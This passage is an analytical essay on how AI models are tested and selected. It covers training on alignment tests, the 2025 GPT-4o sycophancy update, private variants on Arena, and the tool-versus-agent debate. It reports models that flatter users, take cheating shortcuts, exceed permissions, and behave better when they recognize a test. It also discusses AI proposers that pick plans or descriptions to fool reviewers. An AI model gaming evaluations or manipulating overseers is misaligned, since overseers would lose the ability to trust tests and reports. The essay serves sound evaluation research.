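Someone then has to weigh results that favor different models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that a developer typically has several variants that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes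 Anthropic as making borderline risk decisions by gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good.

### Discarding models or training them to pass

Some of these tests measure alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only one idea in ten works. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it trained 1,000 models, the results would be as follows:

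| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 aligned models | 90 | 10 |
| 900 misaligned models | 90 | 810 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so a company that tries ideas at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one, after five or six attempts on average. This is much better than the 10% it started with, but still a poor basis for releasing a powerful system.

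Now suppose the company makes passing the test part of the training, by penalizing the model whenever it fails. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably find that change, because it is easier than making the model aligned. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 of them are aligned, so the probability that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

Using a test only to accept or reject finished models, and not to train them, is called *validation*. Training on the test makes its results less informative, just as a driving test reveals much less about learners who practiced only the test route than about those who practiced on all sorts of roads.

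Validation and training both select for models that pass, but in this example they differ in effect as well as strength. Discarding the models that fail leaves the others unchanged, so the test stays as accurate as it was. Training changes the models in whatever way raises the score, including ways that only hide the problem.

### When validation hardly helps

The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass validation as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

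Several tests together can do much better than one, but as with panels of AI judges, the number of tests matters less than how much their mistakes overlap. In the original example, a model that passed two such tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned if the tests made independent mistakes. If the second test passed every model that the first one passed, the chance would still be 50%.

The example also treats each training run as an independent 10% chance of producing an aligned model. In practice, the same people design most of a company's recipes and use similar data, so the recipes may largely succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the recipes produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none of them does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two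 results cancel out and the probability returns to 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A company that kept retraining until a model passed would get a pass after about ten attempts on average, even if all of its models were misaligned.

### When training on the test is better

Training on the test can still be the better choice. The chance that a passing model is aligned depends on two things:

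odds after passing = odds before the test × (aligned pass rate ÷ misaligned pass rate)

Training on the test usually lowers the second factor, but it may raise the first. The table compares some possibilities, with invented figures:

| | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test held back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training only hides problems | 10% | 1 | 10% |
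| Training helps, test partly spoiled | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Training helps a lot, test useless | 60% | 1 | 60% |

The last two rows are most plausible if training happens early. A weak model may be unable to fake good behavior, so rewarding good behavior at that stage could shape what the model becomes, and the habit might persist as it grows more capable. By the end of training, a capable model might pass the same test whatever its goals were. It is hard to say which row describes real systems, because measuring these figures would require knowing which models are truly aligned.

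The number of training runs a company can afford also matters. If the test is held back from training, only 18% of models pass, so there is a 55% chance that three runs all fail. A company that can't afford a fourth might then release one of the failures, which would have about a 1% chance of being aligned. For such a company, improving the odds on the first attempt could be worth more than keeping the test accurate.

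Some tests shouldn't influence training. For example, if developers reward models for reporting few of their own mistakes, a mostly honest model that admits small errors does worse than a dishonest one that admits none.

### How repeated selection turns into training

When an expensive model fails a test, developers would sensibly look at how it failed, change the training recipe and test again, since starting over from an unrelated idea is wasteful and ignores what the failure revealed. But each change adapts the recipe to the test, so this is a slow form of training on the test, with people making the adjustments.

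In the original example, suppose the company adjusts each of the 820 failing models until it passes. If the adjustments fixed one in ten of the misaligned models among them and hid the problem in the rest, 18% of the passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% if the company had discarded the failures. The adjustments would have to fix about half of those misaligned models to do as well as discarding the failures.

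SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how a model failed a test, was fixed and was retested. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model would refuse requests for help with evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when the separate filtering software was switched off. SecureBio reported this on October 30 and received an updated variant on November 6. The updated variant refused every request in the same test. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

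Outside testing worked as it should here, since it found a weakness before the public release on November 17. But the second result is weaker evidence than the same score on the first attempt would have been, because a variant that had learned to refuse only this kind of request would have passed, as would one that had learned to refuse dangerous requests in general.

A test can also be unreliable before any model has failed it, if it shares a fault with the ratings used in training. When users' approval both shapes a model and decides whether to release it, the test will tend to miss the same problems that the training ratings missed. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2025.

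### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers created many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it every day.

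Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check and thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. This tendency to flatter and agree is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began replacing the model with an earlier version, which took about a day.

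OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also measured thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so they were poorly suited to detecting the problem. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH.

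OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, and OpenAI based its final decision on the numbers.

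For a problem this serious, the testers probably should have had a veto, but one case isn't enough to judge how reliable vibe checks are. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and neither account includes a count of those.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. An older version would have been less sycophantic, but it lacked GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which the company wanted to keep. OpenAI was choosing between whole models, so it couldn't keep GG's coding ability without its flattery. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring and summer.

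OpenAI promised to treat behavioral issues, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of each update. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less likely to validate whatever users said.

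Some of this has since become more formal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from wider use even inside the company. OpenAI introduced these tests because of Astra's hacking ability, though, so they are not simply a result of the sycophancy episode.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also use the public to choose between variants. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. News organizations and AI companies closely follow the leaderboard.

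Singh and colleagues examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies were privately testing many unreleased variants. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A company could look at the private scores and publish only the best one.

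The best score will be too high even if all the variants are equally good, because of the winner's curse described earlier. Each score contains some random error from the limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of n equal variants will on average appear at about the point below which a fraction

(n − 0.375) ÷ (n + 0.25)

of the distribution lies. For n = 27, this is 97.7%, which is two standard errors above the true score. Scores in the study had 95% confidence intervals of about ±21 points, so one standard error was about 11 points. These are the resulting errors:

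| Equal variants tested | Winner's average error, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 24 |

A 21-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes against an equally good model. But the leaderboard is so crowded that 21 points can move a model up several places.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model. Both variants had looked like good candidates for release, and they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

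### What the leaderboard dispute was about

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several variants. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

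The main disagreement was over the size of the effect. The paper gives two figures from its simulation. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

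That estimate fits the table reasonably well. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes would cut the 24 points for 50 variants to 12. Arena seems right that selecting on luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points.

Larger gains are possible if the variants truly differ. If their real scores vary as much as the random error does, the best of 27 would appear about 30 points above average, and 15 of those points would be real. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this is no problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

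Collecting more votes helps identify better models only if voters prefer better models. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct for voters who like a chatty or flattering style. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that first ranked highly on LMArena was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

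Companies can also use the site to train the models they test there, because they receive data from the conversations. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with real voters. The objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but a large gain on a related benchmark with limited benefits elsewhere is what one would expect from practicing on the test.

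The site has since changed several rules. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site started a public list of retired models in June 2025 and planned to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required a company that gets a score before a model's public launch to confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the models differ, Arena removes the score. A model tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes.

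The researchers' first two recommendations were to publish every private score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The 2026 policy does neither. Companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with more than 400 public models, but readers can't tell from these totals whether a particular winner beat two other variants or 26.

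### Models that recognize tests

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption has become harder to defend because recent models often recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model the most aligned in the world. One piece of evidence was a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without production safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A model that respects limits would score 0%, but so would one that behaved well because it recognized the test.

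Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, found that the model more often recognized when it was being tested. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo could no longer tell from its tests whether Astra was misaligned.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested may understate how often it recognizes a test. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also looks at models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the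 situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

One small experiment did measure the effect on behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice used a task that tempts models to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. These were the shares of runs in which two versions of Claude took a shortcut:

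| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone comparing the models with the line included would think Fable 5.2 cheated far less than its predecessor. Without the line, it still cheated less, but by a much smaller margin. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it does show that a model's score can depend heavily on whether the model thinks it is in a test.

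Misaligned models that recognize the test can undo most of what validation achieves. In the earlier example, one model in ten is aligned. If misaligned models recognize the test 40% of the time and always pass when they do, their pass rate rises from 10% to 46%, and only 18% of passing models are aligned. If they always recognize it, only 9% of passing models are aligned, which is slightly worse than picking a model at random, because aligned models still fail one time in ten.

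Evaluators have started to measure whether models recognize tests, as well as how they behave in them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company, and tested whether they would sabotage safety research and how well they could distinguish a test from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

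### What new tests and published counts can fix

A *held-out test*, one that played no part in training a model or choosing it, almost completely fixes the problem of luck. If Arena scored a released model only on votes cast after its release, the winner of 27 private tests would gain nothing from any luck in the earlier votes. The "preliminary" label is a weaker version of this, a warning to readers about the old votes until enough new ones arrive.

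Held-out tests can also show whether a model has learned something general or just the test. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to malicious prompts with two attacking programs, one that had helped to produce training data and one that hadn't. Each supplied half of the prompts, and Astra resisted both well. Readers need to know how a test relates to training to judge its score. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how the test with the 0% result related to training.

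A held-out test does little about a flaw it shares with the original test. HH would have won again if OpenAI had repeated the GPT-4o A/B test with new users. Somebody had to think of sycophancy before anyone could test for it, and the staff who used the model by hand came closest.

A model can also recognize that a new test is a test, though realistic material may make this less likely. OpenAI also had Astra work through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks based on its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This improvement is smaller than the drop from 48% to 0%, but it is probably a better guide to how the model behaves at work.

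Published counts of variants help readers interpret a score they can't check themselves. On the leaderboard, readers can use the count to estimate the error, though subtracting the full 21 points would overcorrect if the variants truly differed. The count can matter much more for alignment tests. In the case where a company's recipes all succeed or fail together, a model that passed has a 50% chance of being aligned if it was the first attempt and about a 1% chance if it was the third. The count should include failed versions that developers adjusted and tested again, since otherwise a company could report a single model that had taken the test ten times.

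A held-out test also becomes less informative once developers see the results and change the model in response, because the test has then influenced training. An outside evaluator could slow this down by reporting only whether a model passed, which gives developers at most one bit of information per attempt. But developers would then have little idea what to fix, and SecureBio's finding was useful because it identified a specific weakness. An evaluator could instead keep two sets of tests, sharing detailed results from the first so that developers can repair the model, and using the second only once, on the version developers intend to release.

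## When the proposer has aims of its own

A proposer with aims of its own puts bad options on the menu because it gains when someone picks them, whereas a faulty filter does so by accident. For example, a shopping assistant may earn a commission on only some products, or an AI system may have picked up unintended goals in training. The proposer here means the generator and the filter together. It has aims of its own if it selects options by a standard that differs from the chooser's, even if it isn't conscious or malicious.

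### Controlling the agenda

Political scientists have long studied votes in which one person or group decides what goes on the ballot. In a model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, voters can only accept or reject the proposal. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, while the typical voter wants $50 million. If voters reject the board's proposal, the budget falls back to $20 million.

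A voter who wants a budget of 50 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending will accept any budget no further from 50 million than the fallback is. The fallback is 20 million, so the board can propose 80 million and win. The voter judges the proposal correctly and could veto it, but ends up no more satisfied than with the fallback, because the veto only protects against outcomes worse than that.

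Extra options don't help if the same board selects them. From a menu of 80, 90 and 100, the voter picks 80, and may even come away thinking of it as the moderate choice. A better fallback helps much more:

| Fallback | Largest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

When someone chooses among options from an AI system, their fallback is whatever they can do without it. A programmer who could write a decent invoice fix in an hour can reject three mediocre ones and write their own, but one who has only ten minutes, or who has relied on the assistant for so long that they no longer know the code, will accept much worse.

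A rival proposer also helps, even if it wants large budgets just as much. If a second board can put its own budget on the ballot, it can beat 80 with 70, the first board can beat 70 with 65, and so on until the offers are close to 50. This works only if the two boards don't agree to keep their proposals high.

### Asking for another proposal

Rejecting a menu and asking for a new one may or may not improve the result. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) analyzes a proposer that can revise a rejected proposal when voters know something about conditions that it doesn't. Suppose the fallback is 0, and the deciding voter would accept up to 80 in good conditions but only 40 in bad ones. The proposer thinks there is a 75% chance that conditions are good.

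With a single attempt, the proposer does best by asking for 80, which passes 75% of the time and yields 60 on average. If it can revise, then at one extreme the voter rejects 80 even in good conditions, because a better offer is bound to follow, and the proposer gets only 40. At the other extreme, the proposer gets 80 in good conditions and 40 in bad ones, or 70 on average, so the extra attempts help it. The result depends on how precise the voters' information is and how much they disagree.

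Repeated proposals are more dangerous when a group decides. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) models a process in which a proposal that wins a majority becomes the new default, which the proposer can then try to replace. With three or more rounds, the proposer gets its favorite outcome from any starting point, provided that for every other outcome there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer.

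A simplified example shows how this can happen. A proposer and three voters divide 100 points, and each voter supports any change that gives them more than they have now:

| | Proposer | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | |
| Round 1 | 32 | 34 | 34 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Round 2 | 64 | 35 | 0 | 1 | Ann and Cara |
| Round 3 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Ben and Cara |

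These voters don't think ahead, but the theorem also covers voters who do. A single chooser with consistent preferences is safe from this particular trick, since they would never accept a change they consider worse. But a committee that oversees an AI system can be vulnerable to it, and so can a person whose criteria shift, such as someone who judges plans by cost on Monday and by speed on Tuesday.

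### Fixing the rules before the search

Choosers can do better if they decide in advance what they will accept. If the voters could bind themselves to reject any budget above 55, the board would propose 55. The rule would be hard to keep if the board proposed 60 anyway, because rejecting 60 would leave the voters with a budget of 20.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) analyzed such a rule in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. An agent examines a set of candidates, each of which has one value to the agent and another to the person who delegated the search, and proposes one. The person announces before the search which candidates are eligible, and afterwards accepts any eligible candidate the agent proposes. With a well-chosen rule, the person can expect at least half the value they would get by doing the whole search themselves and taking the best candidate, even if the agent's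 interests are directly opposed to theirs.

It is often possible to do much better than half. Suppose an assistant looks at ten laptops, each worth between 0 and 100 points to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The commissions have nothing to do with these values, and the buyer can accurately judge any laptop they see. The buyer's average result depends on what the assistant shows:

| What the assistant shows | Average value to the buyer |
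|---|---|
| The laptop with the highest commission | 50 |
| The three laptops with the highest commissions | 75 |
| One laptop picked for its commission, plus two worse ones | 59 |
| One laptop picked for its commission, which must be worth at least 70 | 83 |
| All ten laptops | 91 |

An assistant that knows how the buyer chooses can remove most of the large apparent benefit of a menu of three over a single recommendation by filling the other two places with laptops nobody would want. A standard fixed in advance does better than either menu, although in 3% of cases no laptop meets it and the buyer gets nothing. Even if the assistant always proposed the worst laptop that meets the standard, the buyer would average at least 68.

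The general guarantee comes from a *prophet inequality*. A gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one, while a prophet foresees them all and takes the best. With a suitable cut-off, the gambler wins at least half as much as the prophet on average. The same reasoning works for delegated search. Let M be the expected value of the best candidate, and set the cut-off c so that the probability of at least one candidate reaching it is 50%.

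1. Half the time, some candidate is eligible, and the person then gets at least c. This contributes c/2.
2. Whenever only one candidate is eligible, the agent has to propose it, so the person also gets the full amount by which it exceeds c. For any given candidate, the chance that no other is eligible is at least 50%. Added up over all the candidates, this contributes at least (M − c)/2.
3. The two parts add up to M/2.

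Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, extended the approach to agents that investigate several items and propose a combination of them. They showed that simple fixed rules still guarantee a constant share of the benchmark in a large class of such problems. Choosing the rule partly at random does better in some cases, but not in the worst case. According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a survey, later work proved that a constant share can be guaranteed whenever every part of an allowed combination is also allowed, as with purchases within a budget. The gambler has no such guarantee in these problems, so delegating a search can be easier than the gambler's task.

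These guarantees depend on conditions that a menu of options from an AI may not meet. To set a sensible cut-off, the person has to know roughly what good candidates are worth. The agent has to carry out the search and prefer an eligible proposal to none. The candidates' values must be independent of one another, which is doubtful when the candidates are drafts from a single language model.

Above all, the person must be able to verify that a proposal is eligible. If one in five of the laptops worth less than 70 could pass for a better one, the buyer's average would fall from 83 to about 69. If all of them could, it would fall to 50, and the rule would have no effect. Many buyers would struggle even to notice the problem, partly because they see only three of the ten laptops. Participants in the hiring experiment described earlier could see every applicant, yet most followed recommendations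 that researchers had secretly tilted towards one racial group.

### An AI that only shows plans

These questions became a dispute about advanced AI in the early 2010s. It began when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed by phone and email whether a very capable AI would have to act in the world at all (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky imagined a program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and then prints the prediction.

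Tallinn thought such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries that step out. His example was a program that queries the system for what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he was more worried about a person using it to seize power than about such a program. He pointed out that a route planner doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two.

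Karnofsky made the argument public in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group that later became MIRI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which contains the relevant part, distinguishes two kinds of AI. Both start by calculating which action would score highest. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely results and the other options that scored well.

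Google Maps is Karnofsky's main example of a tool. It scores several routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to get another. A tool might misinterpret the question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displays the results. He expected that most software could run this way, and that people could gain experience with a tool before letting it act.

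Google Maps is a favorable example, though. Drivers can see the whole route, they usually have some idea of the area, and they find out within the hour whether the advice was good. They can also fall back on road signs, which work decently. A plan for reorganizing a hospital or designing a drug offers much less of this protection.

### Explaining a plan to its reader

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, responding for the Singularity Institute, argued that Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and that a system that solved much harder problems would need many more shortcuts. The best plan it found would therefore depend partly on the goal and partly on which plans its search method could easily produce.

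Another objection was that displaying the result is not as simple as Karnofsky assumed. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. A more advanced system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no person could confirm that the protein would fold as the system predicted.

Designers could respond by requiring explanations that people understand, but the system would then have to predict how different explanations would affect the reader's beliefs and choose one on that basis. Yudkowsky thinks this makes explaining a plan an optimization problem that includes a person, and that it can go wrong in much the same ways as acting in the world. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient is certain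 to die soon. The patient gives up and dies, so the prediction comes true and no money is spent on treatment.

In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a discussion from the same year, one commenter replied to this example. They argued that a tool would normally find the answer first and then present it in a separate step, so the presentation wouldn't serve to make the answer come true. Someone would have to program the harmful behavior deliberately, they said. They admitted that each detail added to this description made it less certain that most powerful AIs would be built to fit it.

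Karnofsky proposed something similar in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply. The system would print its plan by a fixed procedure that doesn't try to achieve anything, and another fixed procedure would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would keep adjusting the system until its plans looked safe, and then carry them out by other means.

Yudkowsky objected that every plan has far too many effects to list, so deciding which ones to show the user requires knowing which ones matter to them. Suppose one of two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. If the system doesn't represent music as something people value, its description of that plan may omit the loss. Karnofsky replied that developers regularly build usable displays for programs whose calculations nobody could follow, such as Google Maps.

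Under Karnofsky's fixed procedure, the display has no tendency to mislead readers because it isn't selected for its effect on them. But the procedure doesn't solve the problem of the missing music collection. A coding tool that always lists the files a fix changes is hard to use for manipulation, but the list will show that the fix deletes customer records only if the designers thought to include database changes.

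Yudkowsky also tried to describe "what is being gained, and how much is being gained" when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but reported little progress. Models of agenda control and delegated search provide part of the answer. A veto secures the fallback, and a rule fixed in advance can secure at least half of the best result. Both require a person who can judge the proposal, and in most of Yudkowsky's examples nobody can.

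### Will tools stay tools?

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default because most software did. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. People overlook this because the programs they see are the ones that ask for approval. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds the economic argument that AIs limited to advising people will be less capable and less valuable than AIs that act and learn from the results.

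This part of the dispute has largely gone against Karnofsky. The coding agents described at the start edit files and run commands, and they offer a menu of finished attempts only at the end, if at all. But tools may still be safer, even though companies prefer agents. If anything, whether they are safer is now a more practical question, because a company that gives up an agent's speed will want to know what safety it gains.

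### Plans that survive review

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what a very capable tool might list if someone asked it for ways to prevent human suffering. He thought the list might begin with thousands of ways to kill everyone, followed by thousands of ways to lobotomize them, and might not include a good plan at all. People would then not have the easy choice an optimist might expect, between killing everyone and curing all diseases. The list would still be useful, because the developers could see that they had described the goal badly and try again.

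The tool would be useful only if people could tell what its plans would do. Even a plan that would kill everyone would be written as steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and running a certain program. People would therefore depend almost entirely on the tool's summaries. They couldn't train it to summarize well by comparing different summaries of such plans, because they wouldn't know what the plans would do. They could train it on simple problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong considered this weak protection for plans that affect everyone.

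Armstrong also argued that human review changes which plans can succeed. If a plan requires killing people one after another, those carrying it out will stop after the first or second death. An agent could complete such a plan, but a tool would gain nothing by proposing it. A tool's plan works only if people never want to stop it, or don't want to until it is too late. He concluded that such plans would tend to be seductive.

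A commenter pointed out that the same pressure could make the plans better, since a plan that people would refuse to carry out isn't effective. Both effects seem possible, because review removes the plans that people recognize as harmful. This improves the options where people can reliably recognize harm, but elsewhere it favors plans whose harm is hidden.

In a later post, *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong added that the tool itself is usually its owner's most effective resource. The best plan for almost any goal would therefore give the AI a larger role. A person who repeatedly accepted such plans could turn a tool into an agent without deciding to.

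Other commenters thought Armstrong had misdescribed the tool. As one of them put it, a tool isn't trying to bring about a high score, and only reports which plans would score highly. It has no reason to care whether anyone accepts them. The disagreement turns on what the score measures, which a small example with invented figures can show:

| Plan and description | Score if people carry it out | Chance they accept it | Score × chance |
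|---|---|---|---|
| Modest plan, honest description | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Extreme plan, honest description | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Extreme plan, flattering description | 100 | 50% | 50 |

A tool that ranks plans by the second column puts the extreme plan first. But the description doesn't affect that score, so the ranking doesn't favor the flattering version, and people who read the honest one will almost always reject the plan. A system that ranks by the last column selects the flattering description, even though nobody programmed it to deceive.

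The commenters are right about the first kind of system, and Armstrong about the second. The first kind is harder to build than it sounds, because what a plan achieves usually depends on how people respond to it. Training on human approval also pushes a system towards the second kind, as the earlier experiments with convincing wrong answers suggest. A chatbot can therefore come to choose its answers for the reaction they produce in the reader, even if it only displays text.

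### Answers that nobody reads

One way to keep the reader's reaction out of the score is to reward the AI only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual Oracle, where an Oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Most of the time, the designers switch it off as soon as it answers, give it no reward, and then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer from everyone, compares it with what later happens, and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI therefore can't gain anything by influencing people with its answers.

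They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that people read were partly self-fulfilling, because investors and customers reacted to them. In those cases, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a prediction of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for those that people read. As the designers intended, it had learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody read the prediction.

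The design suits questions with measurable answers. A plan is harder to test, because the software can only measure whether it works if someone carries it out, and in the hidden cases that would mean carrying out a plan nobody had read. The same paper also proposes reversing the filtered menu, so that people list answers they consider safe and the AI may only select one of them.

### Aiming at the evaluation

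The dispute about tools has a more recent counterpart about how an AI plans internally. Some alignment researchers consider it a basic design mistake to train an AI to find the plan that a reviewer rates highest, however good the reviewer is. The reviewer may be a person or a model that imitates one.

They argue that an AI trained this way aims for high evaluations, not good plans as such. Two students may work equally hard for a chemistry exam, one to learn chemistry and the other for the grade. Nobody can tell them apart until the second works out how the examiner marks. While the AI is weaker than the reviewer, producing a good plan is the easiest way to get a high evaluation. Once it is capable enough, finding the reviewer's mistakes may be easier.

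The number of possible plans makes this worse. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If only one in a trillion would fool the reviewer into giving top marks, that is still 100 million plans, and a thorough search for the highest evaluation is a search for those plans. Improving the reviewer makes them rarer, but the proposer and the reviewer still work against each other. The proposed alternative is an AI that cares about the result itself. Like a person planning a trip to the store, it would think of two or three sensible plans and pick one, without searching for the plan that would most impress a reviewer.

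Critics reply that considering only two or three plans provides no safety until one knows how the AI came up with them. A capable AI's first three ideas are far from random, because training has strongly selected for the kind of idea it has. Suppose one AI puts a hidden flaw in one plan out of a million, and another puts it in every plan. If each offers three plans, a reviewer who can't see the flaw will find both sets equally convincing.

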